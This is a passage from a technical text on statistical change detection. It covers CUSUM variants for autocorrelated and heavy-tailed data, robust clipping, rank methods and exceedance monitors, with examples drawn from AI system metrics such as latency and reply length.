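Averaging removes much of the autocorrelation because most readings in one batch are far in time from most readings in the next. In the example stream, neighbouring batch averages have a correlation of 0.29 for batches of 10 readings, 0.14 for batches of 20 and 0.05 for batches of 50. The operator runs an ordinary CUSUM on the averages, using their own standard deviation. Ignoring even a correlation of 0.14 could cut the ARL by as much as half.

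Batching doesn't recover any of the evidence lost to autocorrelation, and it adds about half a batch to the average delay. A drift usually begins partway through a batch, where earlier readings dilute it, and the alarm can come only when the batch ends, even if the system has failed completely. With batches of 20, the delay in the example is roughly 65 readings.

The operator can instead slide the batch forward one reading at a time. Tian and Safikhani (2024) do this for many metrics at once in *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models*, and call the batch length a "pre-specified detection delay". Their detector tests for changes in how each metric depends on earlier values of all the metrics, so it could respond to a change in autocorrelation that leaves every average the same. Its threshold comes from a normal approximation rather than simulation.

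### Whitening and the weakened shift

For an AR(1) stream with mean zero, whitening subtracts the prediction r·x_(t−1) from each reading, which leaves the residual

y_t = x_t − r·x_(t−1).

Before a change, the residuals are independent if the model is correct, so standard thresholds apply again. But whitening also removes most of a lasting shift. If the mean rises by δ, the first residual after the change also rises by δ, because its prediction still comes from a reading at the old level. Later predictions are higher by rδ, so later residuals are higher by only (1 − r)δ.

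If the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.6 at r = 0.8. A shift of one marginal standard deviation therefore moves the first residual by 1/0.6 = 1.67 residual standard deviations and every later one by 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The table gives the same calculation for other values of r. The last column gives Siegmund's approximation for a CUSUM tuned to the later residuals, ignoring the larger first one.

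| r | Shift in first residual | Shift in later residuals | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 0.16 | 140 |

These delays match those from raising the threshold because each later residual provides evidence of 0.33²/2, or 1/18, which equals δ²/(2v) with δ = 1 and v = 9. Whitening makes false alarms easier to control, but it can't speed up detection unless the detector makes good use of the first residual, which at r = 0.8 provides as much evidence as 25 later ones.

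A Shewhart chart on the residuals depends heavily on the first one after the shift. With an upper limit of three standard deviations and r = 0.8, the chart has a 9% chance of an alarm on that reading. If there is no alarm, the chance drops to 0.4% per reading, and the average further wait is about 260 readings. A CUSUM tuned to the later residuals gains little from the first one, which raises its total slightly and saves only a few readings.

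In *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) built a test that checks every possible change time in a moving window for the whole pattern of one large residual followed by smaller ones. They compared it with a two-sided CUSUM on residuals, using AR(1) streams with known coefficients from −0.95 to 0.95 and shifts of up to two marginal standard deviations. Both detectors had an ARL of 370.

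Across all settings, the median ratio of the CUSUM's delay to the window test's was 0.96, so neither had a general advantage. The CUSUM's delay was up to 43% shorter, mainly for small shifts. For large shifts in strongly autocorrelated streams, the window test was up to 34 times faster, because the first residual alone could trigger an alarm. The best CUSUM for those streams had such a high allowance k that it worked almost like a Shewhart chart.

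Some changes shift every residual by the same amount instead of producing a large first residual. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe such a case. They write the stream as x_t = μ + r·x_(t−1) + e_t and let the constant μ change. Detecting this change is identical to detecting a shift in independent data, so autocorrelation has no effect.

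This doesn't contradict the table, because a change in μ affects the level differently. If μ rises by one residual standard deviation and r = 0.8, the mean of the readings gradually rises by 1/(1 − r) = 5 residual standard deviations, or three marginal standard deviations. This change is much larger than the one in the table. A model update that lowers accuracy on every task would move the level at once, while a rise in traffic that slowly lengthens a queue would act more like a change in μ.

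### A likelihood ratio for autocorrelated data

AR(p)-FOCuS (Fan and colleagues, July 2026) extends FOCuS, the fast algorithm for computing the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR), to streams in which each reading depends on the previous p. It weights each residual appropriately.

Let ρ_1, …, ρ_p be the autoregressive coefficients. If the mean rises by δ, the i-th residual after the change rises by c_i·δ, where

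c_1 = 1, c_2 = 1 − ρ_1, c_3 = 1 − ρ_1 − ρ_2, and so on,

until c_(p+1) = 1 − ρ_1 − … − ρ_p, which applies to every residual after that. The first p residuals can therefore all have different shifts. In one of the AR(3) models that Fan and colleagues simulated, with coefficients 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, the multipliers are 1, 0.3, 0 and then 0.1 for good. The third residual contains no information about the shift.

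With a known baseline and residuals scaled to variance 1, the log-likelihood ratio for a change just after reading τ is

Σ c_i·δ·(y_(τ+i) − c_i·δ/2),

where the sum covers all the residuals since τ. The value of δ that fits best gives

(Σ c_i·y_(τ+i))² / (2 Σ c_i²).

If every c_i equals 1, this is the ordinary GLR. Running ordinary FOCuS on whitened data assumes these values, so it gives the informative first residual no more weight than any other.

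Ordinary FOCuS can safely delete candidate change times because each new reading adds the same amount to all of them. That isn't true here for the p most recent candidates, which still have their own multipliers, so the algorithm handles them separately:

1. Whiten the new reading.
2. Take the candidate that is now more than p readings old, add it to the main FOCuS list, and delete any candidates that can no longer be the best.
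3. Add the new residual's contribution, which is the same for every candidate on the main list but different for each of the p recent ones.
4. Find the largest likelihood ratio among both groups, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

The average number of stored candidates still grows only logarithmically with the stream's length. A version for an unknown baseline mean works similarly.

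### How AR(p)-FOCuS performed in simulations

Fan and colleagues compared it with ordinary FOCuS, run separately on raw and whitened readings. The streams had 10,000 readings, with a shift at reading 5,000. Some were AR(1) with coefficients of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and others were AR(2) or AR(3). The researchers set each detector's threshold by simulation to give false alarms in 5% of streams without a change, and ran 100 replications per setting.

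With known coefficients, the three methods performed about equally at weak autocorrelation, and AR(p)-FOCuS's advantage over both alternatives grew as the autocorrelation became stronger. However, the shift was 5 and the model's fresh noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the first residual moved by five standard deviations. This strongly favours a method that gives that residual extra weight. The advantage would be smaller for the modest shifts that are hardest to detect. With only 100 calibration streams, the true false alarm probabilities could easily differ from 5% by two or more percentage points.

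The ranking changed when the detectors had to estimate the coefficients. With a short baseline and strong autocorrelation, AR(p)-FOCuS did worse than uncorrected FOCuS because it had to estimate more parameters from too little data. It overtook both alternatives as the baseline grew. A monitor with a few months of daily scores may be better off with a raised threshold, while one that records every request can soon collect thousands of baseline readings.

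The operator also has to choose the order p. In tests with a baseline of 4,000 readings, assuming too high an order slowed detection only slightly, while too low an order slowed it much more. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a higher order when in doubt. Choosing the order with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra coefficients, worked almost as well as knowing the true order. A high order is especially useful for metrics whose small correlations last for dozens of readings.

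Correcting for autocorrelation that doesn't exist can cause real shifts to be missed. In tests that imposed a fixed coefficient on independent data, larger coefficients led to fewer detections. For a shift of half a standard deviation, even moderate coefficients reduced the detection rate almost to zero. For a shift of five standard deviations, the rate stayed high even with an assumed coefficient of 0.9. This doesn't conflict with the advice to choose a high order, because fitting the model can bring unnecessary coefficients close to zero.

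### Network telemetry

Fan and colleagues also tested the three methods on three datasets of performance measurements from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 readings. They estimated the autoregressive model from 1,000 readings and set the thresholds for a 1% chance of a false alarm in one million readings. The detector restarted after each alarm.

The table shows how many changes each method reported, and the average delays of uncorrected FOCuS and AR(p)-FOCuS for changes that both found.

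| Dataset | Reported by FOCuS | Reported by FOCuS, whitened | Reported by AR(p)-FOCuS | Delay, FOCuS | Delay, AR(p)-FOCuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

Uncorrected FOCuS needed a much higher threshold to limit false alarms. It often detected the start of a short disturbance but missed the return to normal. Whitening accounted for most of the extra detections, and the special treatment of the first residuals added between 1% and 30% more.

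There was no record of the true changes, so the extra detections don't prove that AR(p)-FOCuS was more accurate. If the fitted model were right, almost none of AR(p)-FOCuS's 4,030 detections in the first dataset would be false. But the thresholds assume normal noise and a stable autoregressive process, and 1,000 readings can't reveal every cycle or extreme value in a stream of 800,000. Without true change times, the researchers measured delays from the earlier of the two methods' estimates, and treated two estimates as the same change if they were within 10 readings of each other.

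### When the monitor creates the autocorrelation

A monitor that evaluates overlapping windows creates autocorrelation even if the readings are independent. If a dashboard plots a seven-day average and updates it daily, successive averages share six of their seven readings, so their correlation is 6/7, or 0.86. Adding up the correlations at all lags gives v = 7. An operator who runs a CUSUM on these averages with a standard threshold will get far too many false alarms. Running it on the daily readings avoids the problem.

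Some statistics, such as a comparison between two distributions, need a window of readings. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, compute a score from each window and run a CUSUM on the scores. Overlapping windows share readings, so their scores are dependent even when the readings are independent. In that case, windows g or more steps apart are independent, where g is the window length divided by the step between windows, rounded up. A 24-hour window that moves forward six hours at a time gives g = 4, so each score depends on the previous three. Nie and Yue set the threshold with a block bootstrap of the scores. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) develops a simulation method for setting thresholds when the readings themselves are autocorrelated.

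Overlap has the opposite effect on a monitor that tests each window separately. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, tested daily for a change in the previous week, using independent normal readings. They targeted a 20% chance of any false alarm in 14 days. The last column shows how often each method detected a shift of one standard deviation that began on the first day of monitoring.

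| Threshold | False alarm probability | Shift detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22% | 57% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |
| 5% each day, no correction | 31% | 64% |

The Šidák correction is a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni that is exact for independent tests. Both were too strict because false alarms on overlapping windows tend to occur in the same streams, leaving more streams with none. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 51% of streams, compared with 31% here. For either kind of monitor, a simulated threshold is accurate only if the simulation includes the overlap.

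### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Autocorrelation gives little reason to switch from CUSUM to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times. Polunchenko and Raghavan compared the two on streams that start as independent noise with variance 1. After the change, the constant μ rises from 0 to 1 and the stream becomes autocorrelated. Both procedures use the true values of all the parameters. The table gives the worst-case average delay under Pollak's criterion, at an ARL of about 1,000.

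| r after the change | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

CUSUM was faster in every case, but by less than one reading. Detection speeds up as r rises because the same μ eventually produces a higher level, which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. Moderate negative autocorrelation slows detection, and the delays were longest at an r of about −0.4.

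The same paper also reports delays at equal thresholds, but equal thresholds don't give the two methods equal ARLs. With both thresholds at 100 and r = 0.01, the delay is 7.7 readings for Shiryaev–Roberts and 9.5 for CUSUM. Interpolating from the paper's other results gives ARLs at that threshold of about 180 for Shiryaev–Roberts and 630 for CUSUM. The fair comparison, at equal ARLs, covers only the worst case, which in these simulations was a change at the start of monitoring. Shiryaev–Roberts could still be faster for changes that come late, as it is with independent readings.

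## Limiting the weight of extreme values

An ordinary CUSUM weights each reading in proportion to its size, so a single extreme reading from a heavy tail can trigger an alarm. The operator can prevent this by capping the weight, which statisticians call clipping or winsorising. The cap adds little delay in detecting a drift in the typical reading, but it can hide a change that affects only the largest readings.

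### The clipped CUSUM

The clipped CUSUM limits each standardised reading to the range from −c to c before adding it to the total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ψ(x_t) − k), where ψ(x) = max(−c, min(c, x)).

With c = 2 and k = 0.5, a reading of 60 adds 1.5 to the total instead of 59.5. Without the lower limit, one extremely low reading could erase the accumulated evidence of a real drift.

The cap makes the ARL grow exponentially with the threshold again. Suppose that the clipped readings average less than k when nothing has changed. There is then exactly one positive number λ for which

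E[ e^(λ(ψ(x) − k)) ] = 1.

By the argument behind Lorden's bound, a sum of the terms ψ(x) − k that starts at any given reading reaches h with probability at most e^(−λh), so the ARL is at least e^(λh). Here λ is the positive solution of E[e^(λ(ψ(x) − k))] = 1 when there is no drift. Without a cap, λ = 2k for standard normal data, but for a power-law tail the expectation is infinite for every positive λ, so the argument fails.

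For the cubic-tailed distribution used earlier, c = 2 and k = 0.5 give λ = 1.57. For independent readings, the table compares the highest possible ARL without a cap to the lowest possible ARL with a cap.

| h | ARL without a cap, at most | ARL with a cap of 2, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 815 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 5,510 | 6.4 million |
| 20 | 40,700 | 40 trillion |

Capping the readings sets a minimum detection time. Each reading adds at most c − k to the total, so a total that starts at zero needs at least h/(c − k) readings to reach the threshold h. With a cap of c = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 5, that is 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3, so the detector needs four readings to flag even a complete failure. This delay is negligible if each reading is one request, but it may matter for a daily benchmark, where four readings take four days.

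If an extreme value has already distorted the baseline's mean and standard deviation, clipping does not correct them. The operator can instead standardise with the median and the interquartile range, dividing the latter by 1.35 to match the standard deviation of normal data. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) lists such robust estimates, adjusted thresholds and nonparametric tests as the three usual ways to make a control chart robust.

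Clipping can also change the average of a skewed metric. If readings follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0 and variance 1, capping them at 2 lowers their average to −0.05. A detector of downward shifts would register this as a small permanent drift. Subtracting the average of the clipped baseline readings from each clipped reading corrects this.

### The cost on normal data

For a small shift δ, the average clipped reading moves by only δ·P(|x| < c), because readings beyond the cap do not move at all. Clipping also lowers the variance, to E[ψ(x)²]. Each clipped reading therefore supplies this fraction of the evidence in an unclipped one:

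P(|x| < c)² / E[ψ(x)²].

The statistician Peter Huber's usual cap of 1.345 standard deviations keeps 95% of the evidence on normal data, and a cap of 2 keeps 99%. Detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the evidence per reading, so the tighter cap makes detection about 5% slower than no cap. A well-tuned CUSUM that takes 81 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation without a cap would take about 85 with the tighter one.

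Larger shifts push more readings over the cap. For a shift of one standard deviation and a long ARL, capping increases the detection delay by about 16% with a cap of 1.345 and 5% with a cap of 2. The operator also has to retune k, which is set halfway between the average readings before and after the shift. With a cap of 1.345, that shift raises the average clipped reading by only 0.75, so k is 0.38 instead of 0.5.

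### Least favourable distributions

Clipping also has a theoretical justification, from a 1965 paper by Huber. Suppose a fraction ε of readings comes from an arbitrary, unknown source. The distribution is then (1 − ε)f0 + εg0 before the change and (1 − ε)f1 + εg1 after it, where g0 and g1 can be any distributions. Each formula describes a class of distributions, and Huber looked for the test with the best worst-case performance over these classes, known as the minimax test.

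The solution starts from the pair of distributions, one from each class, that are hardest to tell apart. These are the least favourable distributions. With L(x) = f1(x)/f0(x), they are

q0(x) = (1 − ε)f0(x) where L(x) ≤ b, and (1 − ε)f1(x)/b where L(x) > b,

q1(x) = (1 − ε)f1(x) where L(x) > a, and a(1 − ε)f0(x) where L(x) ≤ a.

The constants a and b make each density integrate to 1. In q0, the contamination sits where readings look most like drift, and in q1 it sits where they look least like it. The ratio q1/q0 equals L(x) when L(x) is between a and b, a when L(x) is smaller, and b when L(x) is larger. This is the censored likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the ordinary CUSUM increment clipped at log a and log b.

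For normal data and a shift of one standard deviation, the limits on the readings are −0.45 and 1.45 with 5% contamination, and widen to −1.32 and 2.32 with 0.5%. They are centred on 0.5, halfway between the old mean and the new, because the cap applies to the evidence in a reading, not to the reading's size. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) likewise argue in *Minimax Robust Detection* that robust detection has no built-in notion of an outlier, since a reading is useful only to the extent that it shows which distribution it came from.

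Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, extended the result to change detection. Their robust CUSUM adds up L*(x) = log(q1(x)/q0(x)). It has the smallest worst-case delay, by Lorden's criterion, of all detectors that keep the required ARL for every distribution in the first class. The proof needs the increments to be continuous in x and the two classes to satisfy a stochastic ordering condition. For every level t,

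- before the change, P(L*(x) ≥ t) is highest under q0
- after the change, P(L*(x) ≥ t) is lowest under q1.

A larger increment never delays the alarm. False alarms are therefore most frequent under q0 and detection is slowest under q1, so a threshold that meets the false-alarm target under q0 meets it for the whole class. Contamination classes satisfy the condition as long as they don't overlap, which requires contamination below about 28% for a shift of one standard deviation.

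Moushegian, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* that the condition is hard to check for high-dimensional data. They instead choose the pair of distributions with the smallest Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the log densities. A neural network can learn those slopes from data. Their method detects every change between the two classes, but it lacks the minimax guarantee.

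Robustness slows detection when the data turn out to be clean. If the true distributions are h0 and h1, then as the ARL grows, the robust CUSUM's worst-case delay exceeds the best possible one by a factor of at most

D(h1‖h0) / ( D(h1‖q0) − D(h1‖q1) ).

The numerator is the evidence per reading for a detector that knows the true distributions, and the denominator is the average clipped increment after the change. For clean normal data and a shift of one standard deviation, the factor is 1.57 for a detector designed for 5% contamination and 1.09 for one designed for 0.5%.

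Unnikrishnan and colleagues' simulations at an ARL of 1,000 fall within these bounds. The robust CUSUM took 15.1 readings to detect the change with the 5% design and 11.3 with the 0.5% design, compared with about 10.5 for the ordinary CUSUM. One set of results gives 9.1 for the ordinary CUSUM, but the paper's other figures for the same setting lie between 10.3 and 10.6. When 5% of the readings after the change came from a distribution with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the robust CUSUM's delay stayed between 14.8 and 15.6. The comparison detector was designed for the contaminating distribution, so the simulations don't show how an ordinary CUSUM would perform with unexpected extremes.

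Critics call minimax methods too pessimistic, and Fauß and colleagues agree that they sometimes are. Unnikrishnan and colleagues give an example with clean, normally distributed data and a shift of unknown size between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations. The least favourable shift is the smallest, so the robust CUSUM is tuned for 0.1. It then takes 21.5 readings to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, about twice as long as a CUSUM tuned for that shift.

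### When extreme readings count for less than moderate ones

For heavy-tailed data, the exact likelihood ratio reduces the weight of extreme readings toward zero, whereas clipping only caps it. With the cubic-tailed distribution and a shift of one standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio peaks at 1.92 for a reading of 1.6. It then falls to 0.42 for a reading of 10 and 0.07 for a reading of 60, because readings that extreme are almost equally likely with or without the drift.

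This works well for isolated extremes but badly for a large shift. If every reading moves to around 60, each one adds almost nothing and the alarm comes very late. *CUSUM chart for detecting range shifts* (2015) fixes this by making the log-likelihood ratio monotonic, so that a higher reading never counts for less, and reports good results, especially for large shifts.

Other researchers truncate the likelihood directly. MacEachern, Rao and Wu (2007), in *A robust-likelihood cumulative sum chart*, found that their chart matched the ordinary CUSUM for small shifts and did much better for large ones. Wu, Yu and Zhuang (2017), in *Properties and enhancements of robust likelihood CUSUM control chart*, compared three truncations on contaminated normal data: a horizontal ray, a horizontal segment and a sloping line. The sloping line did best overall. But if such a line keeps rising, an extreme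 reading again has unlimited weight, and a power-law tail would require very high thresholds for long ARLs.

Density-power weighting reduces the influence of extremes smoothly. Zhang, Mei and Shi, in *Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams*, replace the log-likelihood ratio with

( f1(x)^β − f0(x)^β ) / β.

As β approaches zero, the increment becomes the ordinary log-likelihood ratio. When β is positive and the densities are normal, the increment approaches zero for extreme readings because both densities do.

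Density-power weighting can miss very large shifts. With β = 0.51 and a design shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of 2.67 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. Dividing the threshold by the average increment gives approximate delays of 17 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, 8 for two, 51 for five and over two million for ten. An operator who uses this method needs a second detector for complete failures.

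In *Sequential change point test in the presence of outliers*, Song (2020) recommends a β between 0.2 and 0.3. In Song's simulations, extreme values still affected the results when β was 0.1 or below, and a β of 0.5 or more could greatly reduce power. For small shifts in normal data, a β of 0.2 to 0.3 keeps 92% to 96% of the evidence, and 0.51 keeps 83%. Song also warns against choosing β from the baseline. If the baseline contains no extreme values, the usual selection methods tend to give β = 0, which leaves the monitor unprotected when extreme values appear later.

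### The false alarm breakdown point

Zhang, Mei and Shi had a different reason for choosing 0.51. They wanted to maximise what they call the false alarm breakdown point, the smallest share of contamination, ε, that can make the designed ARL meaningless. More precisely, it is the smallest ε for which the logarithm of the worst-case ARL becomes negligible compared with that of the designed ARL as the designed ARL grows.

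An ordinary CUSUM on normal data has a breakdown point of zero. If one reading in 1,000 is large enough to trigger an alarm by itself, the average run length (ARL) can't exceed 1,000, whatever the design. The density-power version has a breakdown point of 23.3% with β = 0.51 and a shift of one standard deviation.

The same calculation works for any detector with bounded increments. The detector breaks down when the worst contamination raises its average pre-change increment to zero, because its total then climbs even without drift. For the clipped CUSUM, the worst contamination puts every bad reading at the cap c. If a fraction ε of readings are bad, the average increment is then εc − k, so the breakdown point is k/c, or 25% with c = 2 and k = 0.5.

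A detector can perform badly long before it reaches its breakdown point. If 10% of readings were at the cap, the ARL of this clipped CUSUM with h = 5 would fall roughly tenfold on normal data. The breakdown point also depends on the likelihood. Zhang, Mei and Shi found that the ordinary log-likelihood ratio has the highest breakdown point for the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. This ratio never exceeds a fixed limit, so a CUSUM designed for Laplace data already clips its readings.

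Another simulation tested density-power weighting on 100 streams with an ARL of 5,000. On clean data with a shift in 10 streams, the robust method took 9.2 readings to detect the shift and the ordinary likelihood took 7.5. When 10% of readings came from a distribution with three times the standard deviation, the robust method scored 0.68 on log(ARL) divided by delay, and the ordinary likelihood scored 0.43. When only one stream shifted, the ordinary likelihood did better, scoring 0.27 to the robust method's 0.17.

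### Signs and ranks

A sign CUSUM adds +1 for a reading above the baseline median and −1 for one below it, then subtracts k. Its false alarm rate depends on the median but not on the shape of the distribution. It can detect only changes in the share of readings above the median, so it misses a wider spread or a longer tail that leaves this share unchanged.

Signed ranks use more of the information in each reading than signs alone. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (Lombard and van Zyl, 2017) ranks each new reading's distance from a known median among the distances of all readings so far. It then makes the rank positive or negative, depending on whether the reading is above or below the median, and rescales it to variance 1. If the data are distributed symmetrically, these scores are independent and have the same distribution whatever the shape of the data. The operator therefore doesn't need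 to estimate the standard deviation and can use one table of thresholds for every such metric. With k = 0.5, the thresholds are 4.13, 4.74 and 5.34 for ARLs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Doubling the ARL raises the threshold by about 0.6, even for power-law tails.

The rank CUSUM behaves much like an ordinary CUSUM on normal data with the shift multiplied by a scale factor. Lombard and van Zyl put this factor at 0.98 for normal data and 1.37 for the cubic-tailed distribution. For small shifts, the square of the factor gives the relative evidence per reading, which the table compares with that of the other methods.

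| Added to the total | Normal data | Cubic tail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Readings clipped at 2 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| Readings clipped at 1.345 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Signed ranks | 0.96 | 1.88 |
| Signs | 0.64 | 1.62 |

The highest possible values are 1 for normal data and 2 for the cubic tail, so ranks lose very little in either case. On heavy-tailed data, all four alternatives detect small shifts faster than raw readings do. The advantage is larger than the table shows, because raw readings also need a much higher threshold.

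In simulations with a change after 50 readings, the predicted detection delays were within about five readings of the actual ones. When the change came at the start, detection took substantially longer than predicted because there were few earlier readings to compare each new one with. No score can exceed √3, so the rank CUSUM also needs a minimum number of readings to detect a change. Lombard and van Zyl say this minimum is at most five for the settings in their table, but their formula gives 11 for one of them (k = 0.1 and h = 17.93).

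One test of the method used 240 differences between two laboratories' measurements of the ash content of coal. An extreme value at observation 103, caused by a transcription error, did not trigger an alarm. The CUSUM signalled at observation 235 and dated the change to observation 214, after which the average difference rose from about zero to 0.6.

Differences between two sources suit the method because they are symmetric when the sources behave alike. Latency and token counts are skewed, and skew alone can cause alarms. When normally distributed readings became moderately skewed with no change in mean or variance, a two-sided rank CUSUM with an ARL of 500 raised an alarm after 113 to 149 readings on average. An operator who can send the same prompts to a current model and a frozen copy could monitor the differences in reply length instead.

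Ranks of this kind are also poor at detecting changes in spread, so Lombard and van Zyl run a CUSUM on squared ranks as well. This second CUSUM compares new readings with all earlier ones, so it gradually adjusts to the new spread, and its total falls back if nobody acts on the alarm.

If readings arrive in batches, the operator can run a CUSUM on a robust average of each batch. *Robust CUSUM control charting* (2013) uses average run length (ARL) to compare several such averages, including the median and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the median of all pairwise averages. A batch median hides rare failures. If 1% of requests become extremely slow, the median moves by about a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single request.

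### Log and quantile transforms

Taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is light enough for the ARL to grow exponentially with the threshold. This suits positive metrics such as latency, where a fault often multiplies every reading by a similar factor. But it exaggerates values near zero. If replies typically have 400 tokens and the natural logarithm of the token count has a standard deviation of 1, a one-token reply is six standard deviations below normal.

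A CUSUM on logarithms detects changes in the average logarithm, which can stay the same while the ordinary average rises. For example, if token counts are log-normal and the standard deviation of their logarithm grows from 1 to 1.3 while the average logarithm stays the same, the average number of tokens, and therefore the cost, rises by 41%.

A quantile transform replaces each reading with its percentile in the baseline, then converts the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution. This works for distributions of any shape, including skewed ones, but it caps scores at a level that depends on the length of the baseline. With 90 baseline readings, every new reading above the baseline maximum gets a score of about 2.5, whether it exceeds the maximum by 1% or a hundredfold.

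### Changes confined to the tail

In AI systems, extreme readings may come from the failures that matter most, such as an agent stuck in a loop. Suppose that replies average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 440, and that the share of runaway replies of about 5,000 tokens rises from 0.1% to 1%. The average reply becomes 10% longer and costs 10% more. But if readings are capped at 2 standard deviations from the mean, the average clipped reading rises by only about 0.018 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 would almost never detect this shift, and one tuned for it would take about 25,000 requests at an in-control ARL of one million.

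A separate monitor for the exceedance rate can detect this change much sooner. The operator picks a level that few baseline readings exceed, such as 4,000 tokens, and records only whether each reply exceeds it. If the exceedance rate is p0 in the baseline and p1 is the rate worth detecting, the CUSUM adds

log(p1/p0) for a reply above the level, and log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) for any other reply.

With p0 = 0.1% and p1 = 1%, a runaway reply adds 2.30 and any other reply subtracts 0.009. A threshold of 13.8 guarantees an ARL of at least one million requests if exceedances are independent. Detection takes about 980 requests, including around ten runaway replies. Every runaway reply adds the same amount, however large it is, so a heavy tail can't cause extra false alarms.

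The guarantee depends heavily on p0, which is hard to estimate because exceedances are rare. A baseline of 10,000 requests would contain about ten exceedances, giving a standard error of roughly a third of the estimate. If the true rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the guaranteed ARL would fall from one million requests to about 1,500.

Exceedances may also cluster, for example when one customer submits a batch of difficult tasks. Hourly or daily counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) report in *A robust CUSUM scheme with a weighted likelihood ratio* that a Poisson CUSUM performs poorly on such counts, and they reduce the problem by weighting the log-likelihood ratio. In an exceedance monitor, giving unusually high counts less weight could also delay detection of a real burst of failures. Calibrating the threshold on baseline streams that preserve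 the clusters avoids the need to reduce that weight, but the higher threshold still slows detection.

An exceedance monitor counts readings above a level but doesn't measure how far above it they are. If runaway replies grow from 5,000 tokens to 30,000 but become no more frequent, the count stays the same. A second level at, say, 20,000 tokens would detect this growth, but it would use up another share of the permitted false alarms.

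## Comparing robust averages before and after each possible change

A clipped CUSUM still compares every reading with a baseline mean that the operator has to supply. Other detectors don't need one. Whenever a reading arrives, they compare the average of early readings with the average of recent ones for many window lengths, and raise an alarm if any pair of averages differs by more than a threshold. On day 100, for example, such a detector might compare day 1 with day 100, days 1–2 with days 99–100, and so on up to days 1–50 with days 51–100. If the early window always starts at the first reading, the detector behaves like a monitor with a fixed baseline.

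Ordinary averages would make this detector unreliable on heavy-tailed data, because one extreme reading can shift the average of a whole window. For example, the nine standardised readings 0.3, −0.5, 1.1, −0.9, 0.2, 60, −0.4, 0.6 and −1.2 have an ordinary average of 6.6, although eight of them lie within 1.2 of zero. The table shows four robust alternatives.

| Average | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
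| Median | Take the middle value | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest values, average the rest | 0.06 |
| Median of means | Average groups of three, take the median of the averages | 0.3 |
| Catoni's estimator | Find the value m where Σ φ(λ(x_i − m)) = 0 | 1.0 |

In Catoni's estimator, φ(x) is log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, φ(−x) = −φ(x), and λ is a scale the analyst chooses (1 in this example). Near zero, φ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary readings count almost in full, but far from zero it grows only logarithmically. If the reading of 60 became 6,000, Catoni's estimate would still rise, while the other three would stay the same. The estimator therefore suits heavy tails better than arbitrary contamination.

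### A detector for heavy tails and contamination

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, analyse a detector that faces both problems at once. In their model, reading i comes from the distribution

(1 − ε_i)F_i + ε_i H_i, where ε_i is never more than ε.

F_i is the distribution of the system's genuine readings. H_i is the distribution of the contamination, which can take any form and can change from one reading to the next. Drift is a lasting shift in the mean of F_i. The detector doesn't require the mean before or after the shift, whereas the minimax CUSUM requires the uncontaminated distribution both before and after the change.

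The model limits the tails of the genuine readings through their moments. For some m of at least 2 and some scale φ,

E|X − mean|^m ≤ φ^m.

With m = 2, φ is an upper limit on the standard deviation. A larger m rules out heavier tails. Shifts below are measured in units of φ.

The detector works as follows:

1. When reading t arrives, consider every window length s up to t/2.
2. For short windows, compare the median of the first s readings with the median of the last s. Skip windows so short that contamination alone could plausibly move the median.
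3. For long windows, compare robust means instead.
4. Raise an alarm if any difference exceeds its threshold, which depends on s, t, ε and the tail limits.

The robust mean is a trimmed mean that *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) describes. It uses half of the readings to find the shortest interval that contains nearly all of that half, then averages the readings from the other half that fall inside the interval.

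The detector needs both kinds of average because each fails where the other works. A median settles down after a few readings, but it can differ from the mean however long the window is. The model lets the genuine readings change shape as long as their mean stays put, so the threshold for medians has to allow for that difference. With 1% contamination and m = 2, the proven threshold for medians never falls below 4.8 units. The threshold for robust means keeps shrinking towards a much lower floor, but the proof requires at least

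20 log( 3(t³ − t) / (8α) )

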